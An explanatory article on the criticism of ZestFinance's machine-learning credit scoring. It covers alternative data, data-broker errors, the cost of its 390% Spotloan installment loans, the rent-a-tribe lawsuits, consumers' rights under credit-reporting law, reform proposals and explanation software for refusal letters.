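# Criticism of ZestFinance's use of alternative data and machine learning in lending

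## What did ZestFinance do, and why did critics choose it as their example?

ZestFinance is a Los Angeles financial technology company that uses machine learning to predict which borrowers will repay. Douglas Merrill, formerly Google's chief information officer, founded it in 2009 as ZestCash, and it has operated as Zest AI since about 2019. For most of its first decade, it worked on underwriting (deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much and at what price) for people whom banks turned away. Its models used thousands of facts about each applicant, many from outside the ordinary credit report. Between 2013 and 2016, consumer advocates and legal scholars made the company a standard example of the risks of such scoring. They argued that the data was unreliable, that the loans were still expensive, that applicants could not see or contest what counted against them, and that neutral-looking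 variables could stand in for race.

### The gap in conventional credit scores

Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep records of how most American adults have borrowed and repaid. Fair Isaac's FICO formula converts each record into a three-digit score. Robinson + Yu's *Knowing the Score* (2014), a guide for advocates of financial inclusion, explains how developers build such a score. They compare two snapshots of the same people's records, typically two years apart, and look for features in the first that are associated with default by the second. If people who had used most of their available credit defaulted more often, developers include credit use in the formula. The published FICO weights are 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and types of credit.

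All five ingredients depend on a person having already borrowed. A FICO score requires at least one account that is six months old and at least one that a creditor has reported on in the last six months. A "thin file" holds too little to meet that test, and some people have no file at all. Fair Isaac estimated that about 15% of files could not support a score. Yu, McLaughlin and Levy (2014), in *Big Data*, a report for the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), estimated that 64 million Americans had no credit history or too little for a score. They pointed out that a lender who refuses such a person does so because evidence is missing, without having found anything bad.

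Alternative data, meaning information about borrowers that the national bureaus do not usually hold in full, was supposed to fill the gap. Robinson + Yu separated "mainstream" alternative data, such as rent and utility payments, which closely resemble loan payments, from "fringe" data, which ranges from criminal records to how fast someone scrolls down a web page. They classified ZestFinance as fringe and considered the predictive value of fringe data unproven.

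Merrill argued for this approach in American Banker's *ZestFinance Aims to Fix Underwriting for the Underbanked*, saying that conventional models rely heavily on about ten variables, so one wrong entry can get an applicant rejected. He also thought payday lenders charged so much because they could not tell good risks from bad. If a fraction *d* of borrowers repay nothing and the rest repay in full, the lender must charge each good borrower *d*/(1 − *d*) per dollar lent to get its money back. That is 67 cents if 40% default and 25 cents if 20% do. These default rates are close to the ones in the company's own pitch. In *How data mining leads to loans for the underbanked* (2012), ZestCash claimed a default rate well below half of its competitors' 40%. A lender with lower losses can afford to charge less, but it does not have to.

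### From lender to software seller

Merrill's story of the company's founding is about his sister-in-law, a working single mother who needed money for a tire and would otherwise have taken a payday loan. His co-founder, Shawn Budde, came from the credit card company Capital One. ZestCash first lent its own money, in loans of $300 to $800. Bank Systems & Technology's *Google-Style Data Analysis For Loans* reported that it raised $19 million in 2011, including $8 million in debt to fund loans. American Banker's *Alternative Lenders Parse the Subprime Market with Google-Like Data Analysis* reported that it planned to put about $50 million of its next $73 million into loans.

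The company then took the name ZestFinance and, in Yu and colleagues' account, moved from making small loans to selling its analysis to other subprime lenders, though it did not separate from lending as fully as that suggests. The only customer it would name was Spotloan, an online installment lender. Spotloan is the trading name of BlueChip Financial, which is wholly owned by the Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians of North Dakota. Tribal lenders claim the tribe's sovereign immunity from state law, including state limits on interest. When Connecticut accused BlueChip in 2018 of lending without a license and charging more than 12% interest, BlueChip replied that state law did not apply to it. The two sides settled the next year without any admission, according to the Connecticut Department of Banking's *Settlement Agreement*.

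Borrowers began suing ZestFinance itself in 2018. Legal Newsline's *Former Google exec's company gets caught in rent-a-tribe class action lawsuits* recounts their allegations of a "rent-a-tribe" scheme in which ZestFinance and Merrill provided Spotloan's capital, marketing and underwriting. A hostile op-ed, The American Prospect's *Freddie Mac Using Shady AI Company for Mortgage Loans* (2019), reports that one suit put the tribe's share of the profit at 1%. The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020) covered about 366,000 people who had borrowed between January 2012 and October 2018. ZestFinance agreed to pay $18 million of the $18.5 million fund, and every defendant denied wrongdoing. That split may indicate who the real lender was, but the cases ended without a ruling on the question. ZestFinance never hid that it did Spotloan's underwriting, and that was enough for critics to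 treat the loan as a test of its methods.

By 2015 ZestFinance also owned a direct lender, Basix, which offered online loans of $3,000 to $5,000 to people whose credit scores fell just short of prime. That year the investment manager Fortress lent ZestFinance $150 million, according to Rao (2015), *Investment giant Fortress just made a big bet on online lending*. By February 2017, MIT Technology Review's *An AI-Fueled Credit Formula Might Help You Get a Loan* (2017) described a company that made no loans itself and sold its machine-learning software, ZAML, to lenders.

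Merrill left in December 2019, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal, and the company adopted the Zest AI name around the same time. It told the newspaper that it had cut all ties to BlueChip and to payday lending. Its customers are now mostly banks and credit unions. De Vere (2024), Merrill's successor as chief executive, reported more than 500 active models in written testimony to Congress, *Prosperity, Fairness, and AI Work Hand-in-Hand*. Zest AI is legally the same company that critics wrote about, but its business is now largely different.

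### From raw data to one decision

ZestFinance did not publish its models, so outsiders know about them mostly from interviews. The two fullest reports are *ZestCash Debuts New Big Data Underwriting Models To Determine Consumer Credit Risk* (Rao, 2012) and *Lender Charging 390% Uses Data to Screen Out Deadbeats* (Lippert, 2014).

Applicants began by filling in a three-page online form. ZestFinance kept their answers and tracked how they filled it in. It added records bought from data brokers and specialist credit bureaus, along with material gathered from the web. Software then compared and combined these facts to create "metavariables". Some had moral names, although they were only statistical comparisons. Stated income means little alone, so the system compared it with the incomes of similar people, and an applicant who claimed more than they earned failed a test of "veracity". Frequent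 moves counted against "stability", and skipping the terms and conditions counted against "prudence".

Rao reported that thousands of raw items became tens of thousands of metavariables. That probably explains why the advertised totals vary so much, from up to a thousand variables in the first model to 70,000 "signals" in a later one, Hilbert, and 100,000 data points by 2017. Most of the 70,000 signals were probably calculated from a much smaller number of facts.

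About ten models then worked on the same applicant at once. In Rao's account they predicted different things, including fraud, short-term and long-term credit risk, and the amount a borrower would repay. Lippert described differences of technique:

- A naive Bayes model checked whether individual traits, such as how long someone had held a bank account, helped to predict default.
- A random forest sorted borrowers into groups without preset categories and looked for patterns.
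- A hidden Markov model used visible events, such as missed phone payments, to infer a hidden condition such as illness.

Merrill compared the combination to asking your ten smartest friends and letting them vote. It produced a single score from 0 to 100 in about a quarter of a second. He would not disclose the pass mark, but roughly two-thirds of applicants were unsuccessful. ZestFinance sometimes lent even when its algorithms predicted a default, because the applicant's income suggested that they would make up the missed payments. This practice deserves more notice than it got at the time, because estimating how much a lender will eventually collect is different from estimating whether the borrower can comfortably afford the loan.

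### "All data is credit data"

Merrill's slogan was in use by July 2013, when the mathematician Cathy O'Neil quoted it from a conference panel on her blog mathbabe, in *The creepy mindset of online credit scoring* (2013). Two years later it appeared in block letters on the company's website. It means that any fact about a person may help predict repayment, even if the fact doesn't concern money or no one can explain the link. Merrill's favorite example, which he admitted he couldn't explain, was how applicants used capital letters. He said in American Banker's *Maximizing Big Data to Minimize Risk in Small Dollar Lending* that applicants who typed in all capitals defaulted more often, those who used all lowercase did slightly better, and those who used correct case did much better.

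The company has since moved a long way from this position. In the post *If alternative data is the new black*, Zest AI's chief technology officer, Kamkar (2024), uses "credit data" to mean the contents of the credit file, the definition the slogan rejected. Kamkar also warns lenders that alternative data can raise costs and make bias worse.

The slogan was legally awkward from the start. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires companies that sell consumer reports to keep them accurate, disclose them to the people they describe, and handle disputes. Whether the act covers a piece of information depends partly on its use. Data that a bureau supplies for credit decisions is covered, while similar data sold for marketing may not be. A founder who says that all data is credit data therefore comes close to inviting regulation of all of it. However, Robinson + Yu note that a score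 based solely on what an online lender learns firsthand from the applicant is not a consumer report. The act therefore would not cover an applicant's use of capital letters on a form, but it ordinarily would cover rent records bought from a tracking company.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which regulators implement through Regulation B, bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires lenders to send rejected applicants an adverse action notice, so that they can learn the reasons. Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent.

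### Which inputs are documented

Accounts of what ZestFinance knew about people vary considerably in quality. Merrill himself described some of the inputs, reporters described others, and only critics mention a few. Besides the sources above, the main source is the Los Angeles Times' *Some lenders are judging you on much more than finances* (2015).

| Input | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
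| Payments on prepaid phones | Bank Systems & Technology | Merrill's statement |
| Use of capital letters | Los Angeles Times | Merrill's statement |
| Web "crawls" | Bank Systems & Technology | Merrill's statement |
| Ten bureaus that payday lenders report to | American Banker | Journalist's report |
| Rent records from the firm L2C; time spent on the form | Lippert | Journalist's report |
| National bureau credit reports | Robinson + Yu | Outside researchers' list |
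| Social media activity | Yu and colleagues, about the industry | Not shown for ZestFinance |

Merrill said in 2012 that ZestCash did not factor in the FICO score. ZestCash could still have used bureau reports, since a lender can read a report and ignore the score.

Critics' claims about social media data were the ones that most often went beyond the evidence. Yu and colleagues wrote that lenders of this type judged people by their social media, and cited the companies' marketing materials in general. When they named ZestFinance, they mentioned only brokers, alternative credit bureaus and web crawling. Robinson + Yu listed social network data for two other lenders, LendUp and Kreditech, but not for ZestFinance. In 2014, 2015 and 2017, the company denied using such data, although its reasons changed. In 2015 the Los Angeles Times reported that Merrill thought the data would be useful but found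 it "creepy"; by 2017 the company was also saying it was not very useful.

No inspection of the models backed these denials, and Merrill did not specify which web pages the crawls collected. Critics still seem to have had good grounds for saying that ZestFinance crawled the web, at least in the ZestCash years, but none for saying that it used social media to score borrowers. The closest recorded example of the surveillance they feared was in China, where ZestFinance helped the search company Baidu score borrowers by how they searched and moved between web pages. MIT Technology Review reported that this work shaped the later ZAML software, but that does not mean American lenders used search histories.

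### Why this firm

In 2014, the NCLC compared seven loan products built on big data. Five came from ThinkFinance, a Texas lender, and only one, Spotloan, came from ZestFinance. On that evidence, other companies were at least as good a target for criticism. Yet Yu and colleagues began the discussion of lending in their background chapter with Merrill, his career at Google and his slogan.

Merrill's own statements made ZestFinance an easy example for critics. At the Berkeley panel he said that "People will trade their private information for economic value," and O'Neil built her post around the line, while conceding that everything he described was legal. A ZestFinance recruiter had written to her a year earlier about bringing social responsibility to consumer loans. Merrill called the Hilbert model "ridiculously stunning" and said it was about 50% better than its predecessor on approvals and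 defaults, a figure based on the company's own review of past loans. In 2010 he had called payday lending "fundamentally abusive," but the loan his company later underwrote for Spotloan carried an annual percentage rate of 390%.

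## Was the data accurate, and did borrowers get better loans?

Merrill argued that more data would help lenders judge more accurately who could repay, and that they could then charge less. In a March 2014 report, the NCLC checked whether such data was accurate and whether the loans were cheap. The report included a small study of data brokers, the companies that compile and sell personal records, and a comparison of seven loans from lenders that used big data. It also covered legal arguments about credit reporting and discrimination.

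### Errors in the brokers' files

Yu and colleagues had fifteen volunteers, all NCLC employees, request or buy their own files from four brokers. Two brokers had no record of some volunteers. The files the volunteers did receive contained many mistakes.

| Broker | Files | Most common errors | Sold for credit decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBureau | 15 | Education (11), income (7) | Yes |
| ID Analytics | 15 | Address (2) | Yes |
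| Intelius | 14 | Address (12), family members (10) | No, its terms forbade it |
| Spokeo | 13 | Social media profiles (10), address (8) | No, its terms forbade it |

eBureau's errors are the most damaging, because it sold credit risk scores and advertised its skill at estimating income. It claimed to draw on 375 variables for an estimate that was "highly accurate", yet it nearly doubled one volunteer's salary and halved another's. Some brokers' files listed home addresses in states where the volunteer had never lived. One file mixed a volunteer with two other people.

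The worst files came from Intelius and Spokeo, whose terms barred customers from using the data for lending. Yu and colleagues replied that a disclaimer proves little, and that Spokeo had paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle federal charges that it marketed its files to recruiters and background screeners without the required protections. But that case was about hiring, so the evidence on lending is limited to eBureau, which did badly, and ID Analytics, which made very few errors in files that held little more than names, addresses and dates of birth.

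Fifteen people is also a very small sample. Seven wrong incomes would fit a true error rate anywhere from about 25% to 70%, even if the fifteen had been randomly selected Americans. They all worked for one nonprofit, and eBureau may have found them easier or harder to describe than a typical subprime borrower. The volunteers could check only what the brokers chose to disclose, which for eBureau was nine fields. Yu and colleagues suspected that the undisclosed data was worse.

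The biggest gap in the evidence is that Yu and colleagues did not connect ZestFinance to any of the brokers they tested, although they reported that it bought data from brokers. The only supplier reporters named, the rent-record firm L2C, was not in the study. The NCLC therefore showed that some data on sale to lenders was poor, which made errors in ZestFinance's data plausible but did not demonstrate any.

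Ordinary credit reports also contain errors. Robinson + Yu cited a Federal Trade Commission study in which 21% of consumers had a confirmed material error in at least one report. This figure isn't directly comparable to the NCLC's, because the NCLC's study counted a missing social media account as an error, and that would not matter in a credit report.

### Would bad data spoil the score?

Merrill had an answer to this kind of criticism before the NCLC made it: one wrong entry should barely matter to a model with thousands of variables. There is something to this. A model also learns from its own flawed data how far to trust each variable. In the simplest statistical case, random errors shrink the weight on a variable by the factor

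V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If a broker's mistakes about income vary as much as income itself does, the model gives its figures half the weight that it would give correct ones. The lender's overall results may hardly suffer.

An applicant whose salary the broker lists at half the true figure is still worse off, however. The argument also works only if errors are independent. When a broker confuses two people, it gets their addresses, relatives and debts wrong together, and software that builds thousands of metavariables from those facts will carry the mistake into many of them. Even 70,000 signals offer little protection if they are derived from a few hundred facts about somebody else.

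Yu and colleagues also raised a problem that would remain even if every record were correct. They quoted Nassim Taleb, a professor of risk engineering, who pointed out that 200 random variables will always yield some "significant" correlations. Two hundred variables form 19,900 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 1,000 of them will look related by chance. If a lender tested 70,000 meaningless signals against default at that threshold, about 3,500 would appear to predict it.

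Statisticians test a model on loans that were not used to build it. ZestFinance's 50% figure for Hilbert came from a review of past loans, which is good evidence only if the model was built without those loans.

### Did the score predict repayment?

Robinson + Yu focused on this question in October 2014. They distinguished mainstream and fringe alternative data from baseline data, such as card and mortgage payments, which lenders routinely report in full to the national bureaus. They called a scoring model "fringe" if it used any fringe data, so ZestFinance's model qualified. The label fits, but it describes the company's most unusual inputs, which were not necessarily its most important. ZestFinance also used bureau reports and rent records, and nobody outside the company knew how much of its accuracy came from those.

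There was much more public evidence for baseline credit scores than for fringe models. In 2007, the Federal Reserve assembled more than 300,000 credit records and found that baseline scores were predictive for the population as a whole and for every major demographic group. Sellers of fringe models had run hundreds of tests, but mostly in private. In the main public study, also from 2007, the Center for Financial Services Innovation examined products from LexisNexis, FICO and L2C and judged them "a reasonable method of ordering risk among potential borrowers", but left many questions open. This result mildly favors ZestFinance, which got some of its data from L2C, but the study did not cover ZestFinance's own models.

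The company advertised "a 40% improvement over the current best-in-class industry score." Robinson + Yu objected that nobody knew how good that rival score was for ZestFinance's customers. This matters because a large improvement on a weak score can still leave a weak score. One common measure of a credit score runs from 0, for a score no better than chance, to 1, for a perfect one. If the best existing score managed only 0.20 on people with little credit history, a 40% improvement would bring it to 0.28. The chance that the score ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter would rise from 60% to 64%. A lender with thousands of loans could make money from that difference, but the score would still misjudge many people.

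The company's other main claim, a default rate well below half of its competitors' 40%, is also hard to interpret, because a lender can cut defaults by turning more people away or by collecting more effectively. Roughly two-thirds of ZestFinance's applicants were unsuccessful. Spotloan deducted payments automatically from customers' checking accounts, although it said it would accept checks. Yu and colleagues warned that this sort of access can allow a lender to collect even when the payment leaves the borrower short of money for rent or food. They found no published default rates for any of the seven loans they reviewed.

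Robinson + Yu's verdict of "unproven" was fair on the public evidence available in 2014. ZestFinance may well have had a better model than its rivals, but it had given outsiders no way to tell. The company has since partly backed away from the broader claim that more data is better, as Kamkar's 2024 warning to lenders shows.

### The case for bill payments

Robinson + Yu were open to alternative data and urged advocates to consider adding rent, utility and phone payments to ordinary credit files. Their main evidence was a 2012 study by the Policy and Economic Research Council, a think tank, of more than four million files that included such payments. More than 80% of the previously unscorable thin files became scorable, and 64% of people with thin files moved into a better credit tier. Robinson + Yu acknowledged that no one could reproduce the result, because the data was proprietary. Their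 preferred option had much more evidence behind it than ZestFinance's approach did, but some of that evidence, like ZestFinance's, could not be independently checked.

The NCLC opposed full reporting of utility bills, arguing since 2009 that it would hurt poor households. Yu and colleagues repeated the argument in 2014. Many families fall behind on heating bills in winter and catch up in summer. In some states a household must receive a shut-off notice before it can get federal help with heating, so claiming the help would damage its credit record. The dispute is partly about whether a low score is worse than no score. A bank may refuse the applicant either way, but employers and insurers also check credit records, and they may treat a bad record more harshly than a missing one. Robinson + Yu accepted part of this argument and wanted consumer protection laws updated at the same time.

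ZestFinance's two most careful critics therefore disagreed about what should replace its approach.

### What a 390% loan cost

For the second half of its study, the NCLC used a standard it had published in 2010 for alternatives to payday loans. An acceptable loan had to have an APR of 36% or less including fees, last at least 90 days or one month per $100 borrowed, and allow repayment in installments. The lender had to assess whether the borrower could afford the loan, and could not demand a post-dated check or electronic access to a bank account.

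Yu and colleagues took the terms of the seven loans from the lenders' websites in December 2013. The APRs ranged from about 134% to 748%. Spotloan, at 390%, met their standard for installments, with payments due every two weeks, but failed on price. It also required customers' bank details, and they couldn't tell whether it checked that borrowers could afford the loans. They conceded that some of the seven loans were "less bad" than payday loans, which typically cost 400% or more.

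An illustration shows what the rates mean in dollars. With payments every two weeks, the interest rate per period is i = APR/26, and the equal payment on a loan of size P over n periods is

P × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

At 390% a year, the two-week rate i is 15%. The table applies this rate to $300 borrowed for twelve weeks. It also includes a payday loan with a fee of $15 per $100, which is within the usual range and also equals 390% a year.

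| Illustrative loan of $300 for twelve weeks | Payments | Total interest or fees |
|---|---|---|
| Installments at 36% APR | 6 of about $52 | $15 |
| Installments at 390% APR | 6 of about $79 | $176 |
| Payday loan at 390% APR, renewed every two weeks | 5 of $45, then $345 | $270 |

At the same APR, the installment loan saves the borrower $94 compared with the payday loan. The saving comes entirely from paying down the debt along the way, which doesn't require machine learning. A defender of ZestFinance could answer that lenders will only risk longer loans if they can choose borrowers well. That may be true, but it is a smaller benefit than the lower prices Merrill had talked about.

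The NCLC's use of price to judge the scoring also has a weakness. At 36%, the lender in this example earns $15 on each $300 loan that is repaid. If defaulters pay nothing back, the lender loses money once about 5% of borrowers default, even before paying for staff, advertising or capital. No score was likely to get defaults that low among people who would otherwise use payday lenders. A $300 loan that exceeds the 36% standard is expensive, but its price is not evidence that the underwriting was poor.

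The company's own numbers provide a better test. At 390%, the same lender could cover its losses even if 37% of borrowers repaid nothing. ZestCash claimed a default rate below 20%. At 20%, an APR of about 175% would cover the losses, and a lower rate would be enough if defaulters had made some payments first. Spotloan charged more than twice that. The difference may have gone to finding customers, the cost of borrowed money or profit, or Spotloan's defaults may have been higher than ZestCash's claim. Either way, borrowers got little of the saving that better prediction was supposed to bring.

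### What the lawsuits added

*Titus v. ZestFinance, Inc. et al*, an October 2018 order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, records four Spotloans to one borrower, Teresa Titus. The first, for $800 in December 2015, carried a rate of 390%. The next three, the last in April 2017, carried rates of 420% to 460%, even though Spotloan knew more about her each time she came back.

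Eighteen borrowers from eight states described similar loans in their *Class Action Complaint* (2019), filed in Virginia. Anastasia Sherman borrowed $800 at 450% in 2016, with sixteen scheduled payments totaling $2,408. At 36%, the same schedule would have totaled about $897. Keisha Hamm repaid $2,912 on an $800 loan and borrowed another $800 at about the time she finished, which was at least her fifth loan in three years. These are allegations from people who chose to sue, so they don't show how a typical customer fared.

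Some of the complaint's figures understate the interest rates borrowers paid. John Glatt repaid $661.50 on a $400 loan, but the complaint gives his interest rate as "over 165%", which is the total he repaid as a percentage of what he borrowed. His six payments over three months imply an annual rate of around 400%. Most of the other rates below 400% in the complaint seem to come from the same mistake, so they are not evidence that safer borrowers got cheaper loans.

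The rates that do look like contract rates fall into a few groups: 450% in the spring of 2016, then mostly 460% on loans of $600 to $800 and 490% on loans of $400. This suggests that the rate depended mainly on the size and date of the loan, and that ZestFinance's score was used only to decide who got a loan, not to offer better applicants a lower rate. The sample is too small to be sure.

The lawsuits challenged the legality of the loans and did not test the accuracy of the scores. The borrowers argued that state limits on interest applied, and that charging at least twice the legal rate made the loans "unlawful debt" under federal racketeering law. Three of the four suits in the settlement named ZestFinance and Merrill. The fourth, in Connecticut, named BlueChip and members of the tribal council.

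The defendants first tried to move Titus's case to private arbitration. ZestFinance had not signed her loan agreements but invoked their arbitration clause. Judge Robert Bryan refused because the agreements applied tribal law in a way that denied borrowers most of their rights under federal statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington later paused the case while the defendants appealed. The case was dismissed in October 2019, during settlement talks.

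A Virginia judge preliminarily approved the joint settlement on February 25, 2020, according to Orrick's *District court approves $18.5 million "rent-a-tribe" payday loan settlement* (2020). Under the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement*, BlueChip agreed to cancel what borrowers still owed it and ask credit bureaus to delete the missed payments it had reported. The cash fund, nearly all of it from ZestFinance, averaged about $50 per borrower before lawyers' fees.

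## Could applicants know what was held about them, or contest a refusal?

An applicant whom ZestFinance turned down because of a wrong or irrelevant fact could do little about it without knowing what data the company held and which data had affected the decision. Hurley and Adebayo's *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data* (2016) based its legal case against the whole industry partly on this problem. It criticized start-ups with an "all data is credit data" approach, which was Merrill's slogan. These companies guarded their methods as trade secrets and collected most of their data without people's knowledge, so consumers had little chance of spotting an unfair decision, contesting it, or working out how to do better next time. That description fits ZestFinance, which published neither its models nor the score an applicant needed.

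Yu and colleagues also warned of "creditworthiness by association", in which a person's family, religion or social circle decides whether they can get an affordable loan. This warning fits ZestFinance less well. The clearest example involves an ordinary card company, American Express, which they reported cut one customer's limit from $10,800 to $3,800 because other people who shopped where he did had repaid badly. ZestFinance also compared applicants with similar people, but so does every credit score, including FICO's. The objection is strongest when the similarity has nothing to do with how the person handles money, and there is no good evidence that ZestFinance scored anyone by their friends or faith.

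Hurley and Adebayo also warned that big-data tools could help online payday lenders find the most vulnerable consumers and lure them into debt traps. As far as is known, ZestFinance scored people only after they had applied, rather than using scores to choose whom to pursue. Borrowers alleged that it also handled Spotloan's marketing, but the settlement left that unresolved. The most worrying evidence is that it lent to some people it expected to default, which is a reason to doubt how it chose among applicants but doesn't show that it sought out vulnerable people.

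### What the law lets a consumer see

Yu and colleagues set out how the FCRA would apply to big data. Information is a "consumer report" if it meets two tests. First, it must bear on at least one of seven subjects, which include creditworthiness, character and "mode of living", so almost anything a broker collects will meet this test. Second, someone must use it, expect to use it, or have collected it to decide whether a person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or something similar. A company that supplies such reports to others is a consumer reporting agency, whatever it calls itself.

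The second test matters more in practice. Some creditors believed that people who buy birdseed are good credit risks. A broker's list of birdseed buyers falls under the act if a lender buys it for credit decisions, but not if a pet shop buys it. A list without names may still be covered. The Federal Trade Commission's staff wrote in 2011 that data could fall under the act if it could "reasonably be linked to the consumer", and Yu and colleagues thought that this should cover a report on the internet address of an applicant's computer.

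By this reasoning, ZestFinance itself may have been a consumer reporting agency once it scored applicants for Spotloan, since a credit score is also a consumer report. A reader suggested something similar in the comments under O'Neil's 2013 post. Yu and colleagues said only that many activities of such companies fell under the act, depending on how the company was structured.

Where the act applies, a rejected applicant can use it in three steps:

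1. The lender's notice names the agency that supplied the report.
2. The applicant asks that agency for everything in their file, often for free.
3. The applicant disputes any mistake, and the agency must investigate and delete whatever it cannot verify.

Yu and colleagues expected big data to cause problems throughout this process. Lenders who used unconventional reports often failed to send the notice, so applicants didn't know whom to ask. Brokers also disclosed very little. Acxiom claimed to hold 1,500 data points on each person, but when a New York Times reporter requested hers, it sent a list of her old addresses. Disputes would be difficult because neither side could easily prove who had visited a website on a shared computer. The agency must delete what it can't verify, which in theory helps the consumer, but Yu and colleagues doubted that brokers would comply.

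Full disclosure might not help much either. Yu and colleagues thought that the volume of data could make a file incomprehensible, and that this might be a fundamental flaw in using big data for credit. In *The Scored Society*, the law professors Citron and Pasquale (2014) identified another limit in the act itself, which gives people a right to the facts in their file but mostly exempts scores and other "predictors" made from those facts. A 2003 amendment lets consumers buy their credit score and see up to four "key factors" behind it, but not how much each one mattered.

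Suppose a woman requests her file and finds six past addresses, all correct, so she has nothing to dispute. ZestFinance may have given her a low score on its "stability" metavariable for having so many addresses, but that score probably counts as a predictor, which the file need not include.

The act also does not cover what a lender learns for itself. MIT Technology Review reported that ZestFinance later found useful signals in a card issuer's help-desk call records. Customers who called to ask for more time to pay were fairly reliable. When a lender relies only on its own records, an applicant has no outside agency to ask for a file. The ECOA still entitles a rejected applicant to reasons, so the quality of those reasons matters a great deal.

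Most of this analysis predicts how companies would behave. The NCLC's volunteers showed that some brokers disclosed little, but nobody in the study asked ZestFinance for a file.

### Trading privacy for a loan

In a post on mathbabe, O'Neil objected to the data collection itself, a concern that better notices and accurate files would not resolve. Merrill had told the Berkeley panel that ZestFinance, unlike FICO, knew thousands of things about each applicant, adding "I know you as a person". He meant this as a selling point, since more context should make for a fairer judgment. O'Neil found it creepy and thought it absurd to call the manipulation of people's private data social responsibility.

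The post contains little argument. She filed it under "rant", and much of it is about Merrill's manner. But his remark that people will trade private information for economic value is a weak claim about consent. In a fair trade, both sides know what they are giving up. Applicants who type their income into a form know what they are disclosing, but those whose records come from a broker or a web crawl may not even know that the records exist. Anyone who needs $300 by Friday is also in a poor position to bargain, and most of ZestFinance's applicants supplied information and got no loan in return.

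Merrill could fairly answer that nobody had to apply, and that some people whom banks had refused got loans. Many of them might have agreed to the data collection if he had explained it. His remark would then be true of those people, but ZestFinance would have had to ask them to know that.

In ZestFinance's work for Baidu, people who visited gambling sites or sites selling illicit goods were more likely to default. A lender that uses this pattern may predict repayment better, but it also makes applicants' private web activity part of a loan application.

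### Proposals for reform

Citron and Pasquale wanted scoring companies to follow something like due process, the constitutional principle that the government must tell people why it is acting against them and let them respond. They conceded that the Constitution does not bind credit bureaus, because they are private, but thought people should have similar safeguards when a score can deprive them of a home or a job. Their example was conventional credit scoring, which they considered opaque and arbitrary. In one study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between bureaus.

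The 2014 paper "The Scored Society" proposed that the Federal Trade Commission test scoring systems for bias and arbitrary results, with access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes. It argued that the commission could do this under its existing power over unfair business practices. The commission had already used that power in 2008 against CompuCredit, a card company whose undisclosed scoring model penalized customers for paying for things like marriage counseling and tire repairs.

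For individuals, they wanted an audit trail that records the inferences behind each score, which a neutral expert could inspect if the company insisted on secrecy. They also suggested letting people see how hypothetical changes to their record would affect their score. For example, someone with a bill 30 days overdue might be deciding whether to pay it now with a payday loan or work overtime and pay it later. The loan might be worth it if the delay would lower their score by 100 points, but almost certainly not if it would lower it by five.

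Lenders object that applicants would game a public formula. Citron and Pasquale replied that the signals in a credit score are hard to fake. That is true of a long record of paying bills on time, but anyone who learns that correct capitalization helps can use it on a form, and the signal then becomes worthless. ZestFinance therefore had a better argument for secrecy than FICO did, but only because some of its signals had so little to do with money that a rejected applicant might reasonably question why they counted at all.

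Hurley and Adebayo drafted a statute, the Model Fairness and Transparency in Credit Scoring Act. The Regulatory Review's *The Data Revolutionizing Credit Scoring* (2022) explains that it would require credit reporting agencies to give state attorneys general and the public detailed explanations of their methods. Supporters hoped this disclosure would make scores more accurate and push companies to obey discrimination law. It would probably help regulators and researchers more than applicants, because even a complete account of ZestFinance's ten models and tens of thousands of metavariables would not tell an applicant why they had been refused.

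In *Current Regulatory Challenges in Consumer Credit Scoring Using Alternative Data-Driven Methodologies* (2021), Chopra suggested amendments that come closer to what an applicant needs. Lenders would have to say how they define creditworthiness and tell people what concrete steps would improve their scores. Consumers could trace each piece of data to its original source. Chopra also wanted to restrict data from social networks and to keep browsing data out of credit scores, which would prevent an American version of the Baidu work. Regulators would presume behavioral data discriminatory until a company proved otherwise. They would also encourage companies to seek "no-action letters", in which an agency says it does not plan to act against a practice, often on conditions such as fuller disclosure.

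In *The Promise and Perils of Algorithmic Lenders' Use of Big Data*, Bruckner (2018) was more hopeful about the technology and saw good regulation as the way to bring people without credit histories into the market. But he agreed that the rules had not kept up.

Advocates were still making similar complaints in 2026. In testimony that April, Americans for Financial Reform (2026) asked Congress to reform the process for disputing credit reports and urged regulators to resume work on protections against data brokers. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) opposed a House bill, saying it would excuse resellers of credit data for passing on errors unaltered, even obvious ones.

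### ZestFinance's explanation software

By 2017, ZestFinance was selling software that it said could explain each decision. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist and a customer, praised its ability to explain "black-box machine learning underwriting models". Chi Chi Wu, an NCLC attorney, said explanations would be pivotal, but wanted lenders to show that the patterns were predictive and not just correlated.

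In an interview with Renton (2019), *Podcast 192*, Merrill said that many banks more or less copied the reasons in their refusal letters from a credit bureau. Explaining a refusal is harder, he said, for a lender whose model has 500 variables, each worth about a fifth of 1%, because it has to find the few that mattered most for that applicant. Variables also work in combination, so testing them one at a time can mislead. ZestFinance used a second model to examine the first and produce the reasons for each refusal.

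Merrill did not name the exact method. A common one uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. In an invented example, a lender requires a score of 62, its typical approved borrower scores 70, and an applicant scores 40. Unlike the typical borrower, she has missed phone payments, moved often and only just opened a bank account. The software puts different combinations of these facts into the typical borrower's record and reruns the model each time.

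| Facts taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Missed phone payments | 60 |
| Frequent moves | 66 |
| New bank account | 64 |
| Missed payments and frequent moves | 46 |
| All three | 40 |

The new bank account costs 6 points in every combination. The missed payments cost 10 points alone (70 to 60) but 20 if the software has already added the moves (66 to 46), because the model treats the two together as especially risky. The method averages these:

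- Missed payments: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15
- Frequent moves: (4 + 14) / 2 = 9
- New bank account: 6

These add up to 30, the gap between 70 and 40, and the letter would list missed payments first. Three variables make only eight combinations, but 500 make about 10^150, which is too many to calculate. Software therefore has to approximate, and the quality of the approximation varies.

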